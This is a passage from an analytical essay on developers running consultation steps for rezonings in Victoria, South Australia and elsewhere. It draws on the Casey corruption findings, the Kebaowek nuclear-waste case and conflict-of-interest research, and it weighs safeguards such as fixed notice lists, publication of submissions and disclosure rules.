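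None of this happened under procedural delegation, because the council itself gave notice, received the submissions and referred the dispute to the panel, as Victorian councils do. It would be unfair to hold the payments to councillors against a developer who lodges an engagement report under its own name. A South Australian minister knows who wrote the report and can discount it, whereas Casey's other councillors didn't know about the payments.

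The lesson about submissions does carry over, because a proponent can organise and finance support whoever runs the process. A proponent that also summarises the submissions is best placed to reveal who paid for a letter, but has a strong reason not to. The money at stake is similar too, since a rezoning can bring a landowner a large windfall in either state. The minister who refused C219 could rely on a study by the department's own staff, which gave the minister some real authority as well as formal authority.

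A proponent can also gain an advantage openly, by bringing experts when the other side has none. Several state agencies and two neighbouring councils opposed the rezoning, but the panel noted that they offered no evidence on the supply of industrial land. It gave considerable weight to the evidence it did have, which suggested that such land was plentiful. IBAC thought the agencies should not have had to prove again what was already in state plans.

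### Bias that nobody intends

Penalties for concealment or fraud can deter a deliberate strategy like the one IBAC described in Casey, but they do much less about a consultant who sincerely believes that her unfair summary is fair. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the phrase "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing.

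*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments testing whether people can set a client's interests aside when they try. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four biggest American accounting firms read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those told the company was their client approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.037). They also valued the companies slightly more highly, but that difference was not significant.

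This gap appeared even though no company had really hired the auditors and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". All the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, so they had good reason to be strict. Half of them worked out their own answer before judging the company's, but this made no significant difference.

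The other two experiments each used 112 paid volunteers, mostly in their twenties. In groups of four, they played the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents gave the experimenters a valuation that the buyers and sellers would never see. Agents earned a bonus if their figure was close to $14 million, the value set by a panel of professors. Even so, in the second experiment the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

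The agents knew that their roles had influenced them, but not how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figures by about $0.13 million, but their figures averaged $4.2 million below the professors' valuation. Some agents earned a fixed fee, some a payment tied to the sale price, and others whatever further business their principal chose to give them. The method of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations. In the third experiment everyone earned a fixed fee, and there was still a gap between the two sides' valuations ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Getting to know the principal first did not significantly widen that gap.

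Similarly, a planning consultant may argue for a rezoning in March and summarise the objections to it in August. This evidence suggests that neither a flat fee nor a sincere wish to be fair would make her neutral by then, because she has spent months collecting reasons for the rezoning.

These studies do not show how large the effect would be in a real approval. The auditors' cases had no agreed answers, so the gap of eight percentage points does not show which group was wrong, and the investor's auditors may have been too harsh. The volunteers had a few dollars at stake, no professional reputation to lose and nobody checking their work. In the second experiment, the researchers divided only 56 agents among six combinations of role and pay, so they could easily have missed a real effect of pay. No regulator had to make a decision based on these figures. A field experiment with pollution auditors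 in Gujarat, India, comes closer to real regulation.

### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine has far more cases, because most reports of clinical trials name their sponsor. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

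The reviewers expressed the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would.

| Finding | Risk ratio, company-sponsored against other studies (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
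| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is too wide to establish an effect in either direction.

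The last row of the table suggests that a checklist can miss bias. The companies' studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers found no difference on the other standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and whether they followed them up. They concluded that the companies' results were biased for reasons the usual checks do not detect. Medical Xpress (2017), reporting on the review, listed some possible routes, including how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and words the conclusions. A developer's flood study could similarly follow every step of the prescribed method and still leave out the storm that worried the neighbours.

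Part of this has an innocent explanation. Sponsors were not assigned to studies at random, and a company may prefer to pay for trials of products it already expects to work. Developers may likewise bring forward their better sites. But this would not explain why the conclusions of company-sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results, since a promising drug should produce both good results and conclusions that match them.

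Animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, suggest the same thing. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in the studies that companies had not sponsored. Yet 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. The numbers are small, and the difference in conclusions falls just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, sponsorship affected the interpretation more than the measurements. That would be a reason to worry more about who summarises the submissions than about who counts them.

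*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found a gap among more recent, heavily cited trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and 80.1% of those funded partly by industry. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both figures are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

All of these papers concern published research, and none measured whether it led a regulator to make a worse decision. Economic studies of drugs are the closest to that question, because manufacturers submit such analyses to the agencies that assess new treatments. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed published analyses of whether statins were worth their price. Every study sponsored by a drug company favoured the statin. The review describes this result as consistent with earlier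 findings about the analyses that manufacturers send to assessment agencies.

Medical research also has agreed outcome measures and statistical tests. A summary of objections to a rezoning has neither, which leaves more room for bias. But an objector who reads the summary can complain that it misrepresents her letter, which a patient in a trial is in no position to do.

### Regulators have interests too

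Defenders of delegation fairly reply that regulators aren't neutral either, so moving a step from the proponent to the regulator may only replace one bias with another.

They are right that regulators have interests too. The officer in Izzy's case had a stake in her own view, and planners who have spent years on a strategic plan may have a similar stake in rejecting a rezoning that contradicts it. Political pressure can be strong. IBAC found that Woodman gave more than $470,000 between 2010 and 2019 to the fundraising bodies of Victoria's two main parties, and that he covertly financed candidates for Casey's council. Politicians can also face pressure to reject a proposal, because the neighbours vote in local elections and the future residents of the flats may still live somewhere else. A regulator that depends on application fees has a reason to keep applicants happy, and an official with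 forty open files has a reason to prefer whichever decision closes the current one soonest.

But procedural delegation adds the proponent's bias to the regulator's instead of replacing it, because the regulator still makes the decision and remains under its own pressures. If fees and workload already incline an office towards approval, a favourable summary from the developer pushes it further that way. In Casey, the council's planners put their objections to C219 in writing, and those reports later helped IBAC see that councillors had acted against advice. If the landowners had written the reports, they would probably have left those objections out.

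The pressures on applicants and officials also differ in size and direction. A proponent wants every proposal it makes to be approved, and a landowner can gain millions from a single rezoning. An honest official usually has much less at stake in any one case, and may be pulled towards approval in one and refusal in the next. Where a regulator depends heavily on fees from a few large applicants, this difference shrinks, and giving the work to its staff will reduce bias less.

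The objection is strongest when the regulator is hostile. A council that fears its voters may leave a request for new housing unanswered for months, or consult likely opponents and overlook the people looking for somewhere to live. A developer that can send the notices itself may reach people the council would have missed, but that doesn't justify letting it summarise the replies as well.

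## How a proponent can tilt notice, submissions and panel referral

A developer that sends out the notices has some say in who hears about a proposal. If it also handles the replies, it influences what the regulator learns from them and whether independent experts review any dispute. It can do much of this without lying, and some of it without breaking any rules.

### Notice

In South Australia, certain owners and occupiers must receive notice, and the designated entity decides whom else to approach. A discussion paper by the Expert Panel for the Planning System Implementation Review, *Planning, Development and Infrastructure Act 2016 Reform Options* (2022), explains that the state leaves this open because a change to the code may affect the community more broadly than a single building does. A conscientious developer might use that freedom to visit tenants who would throw away a letter,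 but a less conscientious one might write to the houses behind a factory and overlook the street its trucks will use.

The rules are tighter when somebody applies to put up a building. If the application requires notice, the neighbours get letters, a sign with a scannable code goes up on the land, and anyone may comment within 15 business days. Residents complained that the current 60-metre boundary for letters was too small, according to the Expert Panel's *Final Report and Recommendations 2023* (2023). Mayors and council chief executives raised the same point, particularly about rural areas, where the nearest house may be more than 60 metres away. The Expert Panel proposed that notice in rural areas should extend as far as the separation distances the environmental regulator sets for each land use, so a business that produces more odour would have to notify more people.

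In *Transforming our Planning System* (2024), the South Australian Government supported this in principle but wanted to investigate the distances first. It also agreed on the need for a consistent framework, so that planners assessing an application would not have to decide subjectively how far notice should go. If the state doesn't want its own planners to make that decision subjectively, it is hard to see why a developer should make it for a rezoning.

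The timing of notice and submissions also matters. The Expert Panel's consultation closed on 16 December 2022, but the minister gave councils until 30 January because council elections fell in the middle of it. A developer in a hurry has less reason to allow extra time, and the charter doesn't fix the consultation period. Late notice can also weaken an objector's position in court, since people who hear about a project late will usually object late. In a 2026 case about an offshore oil project, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal explained that delay in raising a concern may affect how it judges the approval, according to Mondaq's *Drilling Down On Deference*.

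A notice's wording affects how many people read on. "Planning update for your area" and "Proposal for eight-storey flats on the factory site" could both head an accurate notice. South Australia's template for letters to neighbours removes most of this choice, but the designated entity still writes much of its other publicity, more of which is now online. In its *Response to Recommendations 1 and 2 of the Legislative Review Committee*, the South Australian Government was confident that social media had made more people aware of amendments than the old newspaper notices and occasional mailouts did. That may be right, but anyone in town can see a newspaper notice, whereas the buyer of an online advertisement can choose who sees it, and the people left out won't know they missed it.

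This makes poor notice hard to detect. The Expert Panel sent a survey to the 335 people who had registered for its events, and about three-quarters of the 82 who replied agreed that it had genuinely sought their input. That is a decent result, but the survey excluded anyone who had missed the publicity. A designated entity that evaluates its engagement by asking only the people who came will also fail to hear from those its notice didn't reach.

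### Submissions

Whoever reports on submissions has to decide how to count them. The Expert Panel received 816 submissions, of which 497 mentioned tree policy. But 279 of those were identical or nearly so, because the Conservation Council, an environmental group, had put a standard letter on its website for people to sign. Trees made up 43% of the topics people raised with those letters included, and 25% without them. The Expert Panel, which had no stake in the answer, published both figures and took the number of letters as a sign of serious concern. A developer that wanted to fell some trees could publish only the lower figure and give a respectable reason for doing so.

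A proponent summarising submissions can also focus on the weakest part of an objection. Many of the submissions repeated a claim that Adelaide loses about 75,000 trees a year. The Expert Panel traced the figure to a report by the Conservation Council, whose chief executive had called it a "rough estimate", and warned against relying on it. The panel still accepted that the tree canopy was probably shrinking, and recommended protecting trees with thinner trunks than the law then covered. A proponent could repeat the warning and leave out the rest, which would be accurate but make the objectors look careless.

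A proponent can also weaken a submission by how it labels it. Suppose a mother writes that trucks from the factory site will pass the primary school at half past eight. The developer's consultant files her letter under "traffic" and answers that the surrounding roads have spare capacity. The summary is accurate and the answer may be too, but nobody has considered the children. The consultant could also treat the letter as out of scope, and a South Australian developer that wrote the engagement plan will have helped set that scope.

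The mother could correct the summary if she saw it in time and could compare it with the letters, but the letters may be published too late. The City of Prospect's *Future Living Code Amendment*, a page about a rezoning in Adelaide, says every submission will be published when the minister makes a final decision. By then the engagement report has already informed that decision. The State Planning Commission was writing the report in that case, but if a developer had written it, the same delay would have shielded the developer's summary from checking.

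People may also write differently when the developer will read their letters first. A tenant may not want to criticise her landlord's plans, and a small builder may hope for work on the site. Councils and the state can keep home addresses off a public website, as they will in Prospect, but whoever runs the consultation still receives them. These fears are reasonable, though it would be difficult to measure how often they stop people from writing, because there is no record of the letters people decided not to write.

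Direct contact also lets the developer make a deal. If it agrees to build a higher fence and the neighbour withdraws her objection, both may be better off. But if hers was the only letter that mentioned the drains, people further down the street may not be better off, because the deal doesn't settle whether the drains can cope.

### Panel referral

Before a dispute goes to a panel, someone has to decide whether it is still unresolved. A developer who moves a driveway may sincerely believe that the change has resolved a neighbour's objection, while the neighbour thinks the new position is just as bad. If the developer's word is enough, the objection will never reach the panel.

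Victoria bans the referral of frivolous, vexatious or wholly irrelevant submissions to a panel, so whoever applies the ban can keep an objection from reaching the panel. According to Maddocks, the test is the planning authority's own opinion, although a court could presumably overturn an absurd one. The word "wholly" gives objectors some protection, because a rambling letter with one relevant paragraph should still be referred.

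If a proponent rather than the council applied this rule, the first problem would be how it judged relevance. The proponent chose what the amendment would cover, and it could argue that trucks are a matter for a later building permit and so wholly irrelevant to a rezoning. That argument is plausible, and a consultant who has worked on the project for a year may find it obviously right, much as the agents in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments kept favouring their own side. She could add, correctly, that the law forbade her to pass the letter on. The letter's writer would lose the chance to address the panel, and the panel would not know that a submission was missing.

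Losses at the notice and submission steps can combine to keep a proposal from reaching a panel. Suppose a proposal affects 400 households, each household that receives notice objects with probability 2%, and a single surviving objection sends the proposal to a panel. If the households decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is 0.98⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. If only 100 of them receive notice, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If the proponent then screens out half of the objections, each of the 100 households produces a surviving objection with probability 1%, and the chance of no referral rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

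| Households that receive notice | Screening of objections | Expected surviving objections | Chance of no referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | None | 8 | 0.03% |
| 100 | None | 2 | 13% |
| 100 | Removes each one with probability one half | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | A single ruling, at even odds, removes all or none | 1 | 57% |

The numbers are invented, and independence is a strong assumption. If households that get a letter tell those that don't, leaving people out has less effect than the table shows. But if neighbours tend to copy one another, whether by writing or by staying quiet, it becomes more likely that nobody writes, even when everyone gets a letter. Screening decisions may not be independent either. If all the objectors mention trucks and the proponent rules that trucks are irrelevant, that one ruling removes all their objections, as in the last row.

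The example also assumes that the 100 households are typical. Suppose 40 of the 400 live on the truck route and object with probability 11%, while the other 360 object with probability 1%. The average is still 2%, but a proponent who writes only to 100 households away from the route has a 37% chance of avoiding a panel, even if it passes on every letter it receives. The proponent might not have intended to leave out the truck route, and might simply have chosen households within a circle around the site.

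Victoria's 2026 Act will make panels compulsory for high-impact amendments. Poor notice will no longer prevent independent experts from reviewing these proposals, but the panel may have fewer objections to consider.

Once a panel is sitting, its findings depend a good deal on the question it is given. Experts asked whether a traffic study followed accepted methods can agree that it did without considering whether trucks should pass a school. The papers the panel receives can limit its review in the same way. A panel can ask for more, but only if it suspects that something is missing, and the panel in Casey had no reason to ask who was paying the residents' group.

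A panel can narrow the hearing too. Hall & Wilcox's *Reform in motion* (2025), a law firm's guide to Victoria's changes, explains that a panel that groups similar submissions may hear only a "lead submitter". If an amendment raises no major policy issue, the panel may also decide on documents alone, provided that submitters can comment on this first. These powers seem less worrying than the screening rule, because the panel has the submissions and nothing to gain from the rezoning. But the choice of documents matters more when there is no other evidence.

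### South Australia's planning review

South Australia lets private proponents run so many steps that its planning review is a natural place to look for how much of this happens in practice. In August 2022 the state's planning minister appointed four people, including a planning consultant as chair, to examine the new system. Submissions called for councils and individuals to be more involved in development decisions, according to InDaily's *Call for urban infill rethink as SA planning review nears end* (2022).

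Some residents argued at the Expert Panel's workshops that the loss of third-party appeals, which had let neighbours challenge an approval, had biased the system towards applicants. Mayors and council chief executives reported that people who couldn't appeal felt unheard and became more combative at council hearings. In an earlier consultation on the code, however, the development industry had broadly supported fewer notices to neighbours and less risk of appeals.

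The Expert Panel concluded that the system was "not broken". It had asked for examples of poor results and received relatively few, out of more than 70,000 applications. This is only slightly reassuring, because a neighbour who never heard about a proposal is unlikely to send in an example, and the government pointed out in its response that many of the approved developments weren't finished yet.

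The Expert Panel recommended letting neighbours appeal against buildings above the code's height limit. The government agreed, but said it intended to exclude places such as the central business district and strategic growth areas, because appeals there might delay housing. It also accepted that people felt they had lost influence over planning.

Most of these complaints concerned applications to build, and few are directly relevant to a developer running its own rezoning. The residents feared a bias towards applicants and may have been right, but they were mainly objecting to Parliament's removal of certain rights. Writing to the minister, the chair praised the system for promoting good community engagement on policy changes, which include rezonings.

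The state's Aboriginal affairs branch wanted planners to consider Aboriginal heritage earlier, and the Expert Panel advised amending the charter to give guidance on how and when to engage with First Nations people. This recommendation applies to proponents who run Code Amendments. Without such guidance, a private designated entity has to work much of this out for itself. This leaves a gap in the rules, but it doesn't prove that any developer has taken advantage of it.

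### The Kebaowek case

A Canadian dispute about nuclear waste has a fuller record of who contacted whom, and Justice Blackhawk set out the history in the Federal Court's *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2025). In 2017 the company Canadian Nuclear Laboratories applied to build a mound for up to a million cubic metres of low-level radioactive waste at the research site it runs at Chalk River, beside the Ottawa River in Ontario. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission approved the mound in January 2024. Kebaowek First Nation, an Algonquin community of about 1,100 people, opposed the approval.

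The company began talking to Kebaowek and to a tribal council of several Algonquin nations in July 2016, before it applied. The regulator's staff also told Kebaowek about the project that year, then assumed that the tribal council would coordinate consultation with its members. In November 2019 Kebaowek asked for its own agreement on how it would be consulted. Two years later the staff were still telling it to use money left over from the tribal council's funding. The tribal council withdrew from its arrangement the next day, objecting that the regulator was using it to avoid consulting the individual nations.

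Kebaowek asked the regulator to postpone a hearing planned for February 2022, but the regulator refused. It finalised an agreement with Kebaowek that April, almost two and a half years after the first request. The regulator later held the record open until May 2023 so that Kebaowek and another nation could add evidence.

The regulator's staff, not the company, caused most of the confusion over whether telling one body counted as telling another. The confusion harmed Kebaowek, which got its own arrangements late and trusted the process less. A proponent could easily make the same mistake, and would have an extra reason to prefer whichever representative was easier to deal with. Blackhawk thought it reasonable to approach both the tribal council and the individual nations, but said somebody should have settled who spoke for whom.

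She found the consultation inadequate for a different reason. The Commission had declined to consider the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which calls for free, prior and informed consent to the disposal of hazardous materials on Indigenous land. In her view, this required a deeper process aimed at agreement, though not a veto. The Commission had not acted on Kebaowek's suggestions, such as holding hearings in the community and allowing more than ten minutes for oral submissions. She also faulted the company's consultation for not meeting the Declaration's standard, though this was not a finding that the company had misled anyone.

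The company promised a forest management plan to make up for the trees it would clear, but the Commission approved the project before the plan was finished. Kebaowek argued that the Commission had in effect left the assessment to its staff. Blackhawk disagreed, because the staff had to be satisfied with the plan before any clearing began and had to bring unexpected problems back to the Commission. She was probably right about the law. Still, promising to write a plan later helps a proponent, because opponents can't criticize the plan before the project is approved.

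She sent the matter back for more consultation. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Consultation with Kebaowek First Nation on the near surface disposal facility* describes the regulator's plan to agree on a process with Kebaowek and the company, then work with Kebaowek on the report to the Commission. The objectors would therefore have helped describe their own position.

That work lost its legal basis on 16 October 2026, when the Federal Court of Appeal set Blackhawk's judgment aside and dismissed Kebaowek's challenge. JFK Law's *UNDRIP's Promise Deferred* (2026) explains that the appeal judges held that the federal statute on the Declaration only sets up a framework for putting it into law later, and that the Commission was not responsible for doing so. They also placed the duty to consult at the low end of the scale that the Supreme Court described in *Haida Nation*, because Kebaowek's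 land claim did not cover the site and they saw no new harm beyond the original taking of the land in the 1940s. JFK Law objects that an old dispossession has become a reason for consulting people less.

At the low end of the duty to consult, the Crown may only have to give notice, disclose information and discuss the issues people raise in reply. An affected community then has little protection beyond notice and honest reporting, so a proponent who tilted them would do more damage than in a case that required deep consultation.

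The law may change again. The Supreme Court is expected to hear a case on similar British Columbia legislation in 2027, according to Torys' *Kebaowek* (2026). McMillan's *Federal Court Of Appeal Rules Federal UNDRIP Law Does Not Incorporate UNDRIP* (2026) mentions a possible further appeal in Kebaowek itself. No finding against the company's consultation currently stands.

### Early contact

Proponents reply that early direct contact improves projects because a company can still change its plans cheaply. This is plausible, and the Chalk River record gives it some support. The company consulted before it applied, and the tribal council commented on several drafts of the environmental impact statement. By the time of Blackhawk's judgment, two other Algonquin nations that had raised concerns had consented to the project. One of them, the Algonquins of Pikwàkanagàn, made its consent conditional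 on the company carrying out all its commitments and measures to reduce harm.

Those commitments may well have made the project better. But Kebaowek, which also heard about the project in 2016, went to court. There is no comparable project where the company waited until the formal hearings to make contact, so nobody can tell how much early contact contributed, as opposed to the commitments themselves or the knowledge that a regulator was watching. Consent doesn't prove that a project improved either, since a community may agree because it expects to lose.

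The company did not need sole charge of the consultation to achieve whatever it did through early contact. At Chalk River, the regulator's staff ran their own consultation alongside the company's and made the worst mistake in it, but the company still offered the commitments on which Pikwàkanagàn's consent relied.

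## Safeguards written into the procedure

When a proponent runs some of the steps, the regulator can give it fewer choices or make sure someone else sees what it did. Many rules that do this take few resources to apply, and several are already used in parts of planning law, but each addresses one weakness and leaves another.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
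| Engagement plan approved in advance | Choosing the method after learning who objects | A plan that misses people the approver doesn't know about |
| Fixed notice list and wording | Leaving out an awkward neighbour or burying the news | People who are not on the list |
| Submissions sent to the regulator as well as the proponent | Losing or withholding a letter | Officials with no time to read them |
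| Full publication beside any summary | Misdescribing a letter unnoticed | Publication that comes after the decision |
| Automatic referral | Declaring a live dispute settled | Whoever decides which proposals qualify |
| Power to order a step repeated | Gaining time by consulting badly | Faults that nobody reports |
| Penalties for false information | Lying | A slant the writer believes is fair |

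### Fewer choices for the proponent

An engagement plan sets out whom the proponent will contact and how. If the regulator approves the plan before notice begins, the developer of the factory site can't skip a street after learning that its residents object. In South Australia, according to PlanSA, the plan must also list the indicators for judging the engagement, so the designated entity can't choose the most flattering measures after seeing the results.

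From March 2027, Victoria will require a plan for every amendment. The Parliament of Victoria's *Friday, 14 November 2025* (2025), the official record of the day the Bill reached the upper house, explains that the planning authority must send its plan to the Minister with its request for authorisation. The Minister can also direct the authority to consult more.

Advance approval is a weak safeguard when the official doesn't know the area well. The official may see nothing wrong with "letters to all properties within 100 metres" because the plan doesn't mention that the trucks will pass a school four streets away. Approval also lets the proponent answer any complaint by pointing out that it did what the regulator agreed to.

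A fixed notice list removes the choice. Victoria's new Act moves towards fixed lists for planning permits, which allow particular developments, and away from them for amendments to planning schemes. For permits, councils have had to work out who might suffer "material detriment", which Johnstone and colleagues blame for inconsistent notice. Planning schemes or ministerial guidelines will now define who gets notice. Where they don't, default rules will apply, including letters to the owners and occupiers of adjoining land. For amendments, the government told Parliament that engagement plans would replace prescriptive requirements such as newspaper advertisements. Some fixed lists remain for amendments. The Victorian Government's *Amendment of Planning Schemes* lists ministers and public bodies that must receive notice, including any other council whose land an amendment affects.

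Anybody can check a fixed list of people to consult, and a proponent can't shorten it. But a list of adjoining landowners probably leaves out the families who live along the truck route. It seems best to treat the list as a minimum and let the approved plan add to it. Victoria's low-impact pathway will work roughly this way, since the planning authority must consult certain groups and anyone else named in the plan.

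The regulator can also prescribe the wording of notices. A review of planning approvals published by the Victorian Government found that notices of amendments used a lot of technical terms. It recommended plain-language templates in several languages, with pictures for significant proposals. Flattering pictures can influence readers more than wording can, and people who commented on the idea asked for guidance to stop councils using images that might mislead.

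### Letting other people see the letters

If every submission also goes to the regulator, the proponent can't withhold one, and it gains little by persuading a neighbour to withdraw the only submission that raises a particular problem. England does something close to this for major infrastructure. After the Planning Inspectorate, which examines these projects for ministers, accepts an application, people send their comments directly to the Inspectorate, which publishes them.

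An official with nine hundred letters may still read only the summary, but full publication spreads the work of checking it among the people who wrote them. Each writer has to check only how the summary treats her own letter, and she knows better than anyone what she meant. The mother who wrote about the school could see at once that the summary had put her letter under "traffic". This works best if the summary numbers the letters and shows where it answers each one. Writers also need time to complain before the decision, which the timetable for Prospect's rezoning would not have given them.

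Victoria's new engagement reports are a partial safeguard. According to Urbis, they will outline the engagement and its outcomes, summarise the submissions and describe any changes made in response. Regulations will define the contents so that reports are consistent across councils. A standard form makes it harder to leave out an awkward topic, but a report that follows the form can still summarise a submission badly, so it doesn't replace the submissions themselves.

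### Triggers and repeated steps

Under Victoria's existing rules, a council that receives requests to change an amendment must refer the matter to a panel if it wants to go ahead without making those changes. A ministerial direction allows 40 days for this, but the state's review found that some councils took much longer. The council must make the referral even if it thinks it has dealt with the objection. However, the requirement applies only if somebody objects, so poor notice can prevent a referral.

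The 2026 Act removes that weakness for high-impact amendments by making referral compulsory. The safeguard then depends on how amendments are categorised. Regulations will define the categories, but the Minister will be able to change an amendment's category in prescribed circumstances. Under the Bill as introduced, a Minister who prepared a high-impact amendment could also avoid referring it to the independent experts by treating it as medium-impact if they decided a panel was unnecessary.

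South Australia has had a similar conflict of interest among its own officials. The State Planning Commission lets senior staff in the planning department give much of its advice on whether a Code Amendment should begin. From 2021 it did not allow this when the department's chief executive was the proponent, because the staff would have been advising on their own boss's proposal.

South Australia's State Planning Commission dropped that limit in July 2025. Its meeting paper, *Delegations under the PDI Act* (2025), explains that in 2021 the Commission had expected private proponents to lead most amendments, but the chief executive had since led many more of them, often to tight deadlines. In 2022 the department had also adopted a policy that the officials who carry out the Commission's functions should not be the ones who advise the Minister. The change extended the power to directors, partly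 so that there would be enough people to keep these roles separate.

These are practical reasons, and separate officials are better than one official doing both jobs. Still, the officials all work in the chief executive's department, and the Commission removed the limit just as the situation it covered was becoming common. Some protection remains, because staff can't advise on amendments of state significance or on any the Commission has reserved for itself, and they should stand aside when a decision may be controversial, politically sensitive or finely balanced. But the official who would give the advice usually decides whether the decision is controversial.

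The Commission kept the stricter rule for the end of the process. When the chief executive ran the engagement, the Commission must decide for itself whether the engagement met the charter and whether to order the work done again, and it can't leave either decision to staff.

An order to repeat a step probably worries a developer more than a modest fine would. A developer that cuts the consultation by three weeks to save interest on the site will lose far more if it has to start again. But the regulator can only order a repeat if it learns that something went wrong, and poor notice is hard to detect.

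### Penalties for false information

Victoria made it an offence from 3 August 2026 to knowingly or recklessly give false or misleading information to anyone carrying out a function under its planning law. The maximum penalty is 240 penalty units, two years in prison or both (Vorchheimer and Sissons, 2026, *First Proclamation of Changes*). Prosecutors now have 24 months instead of 12 to bring charges for planning offences.

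At $203.51 a unit, the fine comes to about $48,800. Even if conviction were certain, that would not deter a developer who cares only about money from using a false traffic study to secure a rezoning worth $10 million. According to the Victorian Government's *Higher penalties and new powers to crack down* (2026), courts can now make a convicted offender pay up to three times the estimated gross commercial benefit. In this example the maximum would be $30 million, so if the developer kept its gain, the expected penalty would exceed that gain once the chance of conviction and a full penalty passed one in three. But courts can order less, and they can't punish a lie that nobody discovers. The prospect of prison may matter more to the person who signs the study.

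The word "misleading" could cover a summary in which every statement is true. But the prosecution has to show that the consultant knew her summary was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, which it could rarely do if she sincerely thinks the summary is fair.

### Disclosing an interest

Disclosure tells people about a conflict of interest but does not remove it. New South Wales has required disclosure in planning for years. According to the NSW Department of Planning's *Political donations audit FAQ* (2023), an applicant for a major project must file a statement if it, or anyone with a financial interest in the application, made reportable political donations totalling $1,000 or more in the previous two years or during the assessment. People who make submissions also have disclosure duties.

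After Operation Sandon, IBAC recommended that Victoria follow this model, and the 2026 Act does so. Applicants and submitters will have to disclose reportable gifts and donations made from two years before the application or submission until the decision. K&L Gates' *Victorian EPA Amendment Receives Royal Assent* (2026) lists the relevant recipients, including the Minister, ministerial advisers, councillors and council staff. If the recipient is a Minister or councillor, the duty extends to gifts to that person's party, and the statements will be public. Knowingly or recklessly failing to declare a gift carries the same maximum penalty as giving false information. These rules have not yet taken effect, and PIA expects the last phase of the reforms to finish in October 2027.

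The duty concerns money that reaches decision-makers, so it would have applied to the payments to Casey's councillors. It apparently would not have applied to the landowner's payments to the residents' group, since those went to a submitter. Another clause in the Bill as introduced came closer to addressing that problem. It let councils reject an objection to a planning permit application if they reasonably believed that a third party, other than a lawyer or someone helping an elderly or disabled person, had written it. The clause covered only objections, so a developer's consultant could still ghost-write letters of support.

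There is also some evidence that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) with 147 students. Some students acted as estimators and guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Others acted as advisers, who could study the jars closely and gave the estimators written advice. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while the other advisers earned more when it was high. In half of the cases with a conflict, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid.

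| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by $2.67 more than those who didn't. But disclosure also led the advisers to raise their figures by $4.00, so the estimators' guesses still went up. The estimators earned least when they had been warned. The researchers suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimator to discount their advice, and some may have felt freer to exaggerate because the estimator had fair warning.

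The setting was artificial, since the advisers were students with no reputation to protect and the estimators couldn't question or punish them. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang let people penalise a biased adviser at some cost to themselves, and disclosure then helped to reduce the bias. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict often avoided it if they would have to disclose it. Both findings are consistent with the coin experiment, and they suggest that disclosure works better when somebody can act on it or when the adviser can avoid the conflict.

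In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

A planning official is in a better position than the estimators. She reads the papers away from the developer, sees many applications and can ask for more information. Disclosing gifts also lets other people act, since a councillor can step aside and a journalist can ask why one didn't. Victoria's rules may therefore do some good. A statement at the front of an engagement report that the proponent wrote it is a much weaker safeguard. The official already knew that, and she can't learn from it which of the nine hundred letters the proponent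 treated badly in the summary.

### England's consultation before applying

England combined several of these safeguards for its largest energy, transport and water projects. The Planning Act 2008 left consultation to the applicant, who had to do it before applying:

1. The applicant drafted a statement of how it would consult local people and asked the affected councils for their views on it.
2. It consulted those councils, a prescribed list of public bodies, people with an interest in the land and the local community. The public bodies, councils and landowners had at least 28 days to reply.
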